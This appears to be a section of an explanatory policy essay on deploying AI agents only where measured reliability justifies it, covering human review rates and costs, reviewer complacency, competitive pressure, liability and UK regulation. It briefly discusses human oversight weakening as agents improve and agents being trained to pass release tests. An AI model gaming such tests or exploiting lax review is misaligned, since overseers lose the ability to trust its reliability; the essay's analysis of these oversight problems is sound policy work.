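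### Deploying only as far as measured reliability allows

Neither testing nor monitoring can rule out every serious failure, so one cautious policy is to let a system act alone only where good evidence shows it is reliable enough. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum standards for each of the four parts of reliability. The standards would be higher for an agent that handles payments than for one that helps with research. Companies would retest agents regularly, because model updates can make them less reliable.

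The policy allows imperfect systems if people check their work. An agent that fails on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a reviewer who catches nine in ten of its mistakes reduces the failure rate to 1%. Without a reviewer, the same agent would be unacceptable for many jobs.

But reviewers may become less careful as a system improves. If the agent's own failure rate falls to 1% but a more trusting reviewer catches only a fifth of its mistakes, 0.8% of tasks will still go wrong. A tenfold improvement in the agent would then have made almost no difference. If the agent's work becomes too advanced for the reviewer to check at all, the rate goes back to 1%.

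Careful review is also expensive. If a company's agent takes a million actions a day and each takes a minute to check, the company needs about 2,100 full-time reviewers. If it checked only the actions that nobody can undo, and these were 2% of the total, it would need about 42. The company would still have to identify those actions correctly, and waiting for review could make the agent much less useful.

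Waiting for better evidence also delays benefits. A medical system might have helped many patients during the months its developer spent testing it. This is a good reason to begin with limited uses, where people can benefit from the system and the developer can learn how it fails, but a weaker reason to give the system powers that could cause irreversible harm.

A minimum standard can also become a proxy if companies train their agents to pass the tests required for release. Independent testers could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

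Competition may be the hardest objection to answer. Suppose two companies would each benefit from six more months of testing, but either would lose a third of its customers if it waited alone. Each may then release early, even though both would prefer to wait. Legal liability can give them a reason to wait. The Princeton researchers cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada had to take responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. But damages are a weak deterrent if a failure could cost far more than the company is worth.

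A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the advantage of releasing systems early. TRT Haber reports that the UK prime minister received the Zero Energy results before calling for a clear line to keep people in control of AI. A British law could require foreign companies to meet the same standard before selling their systems in the UK, but it couldn't stop a developer abroad from using an unreliable system in its own country.
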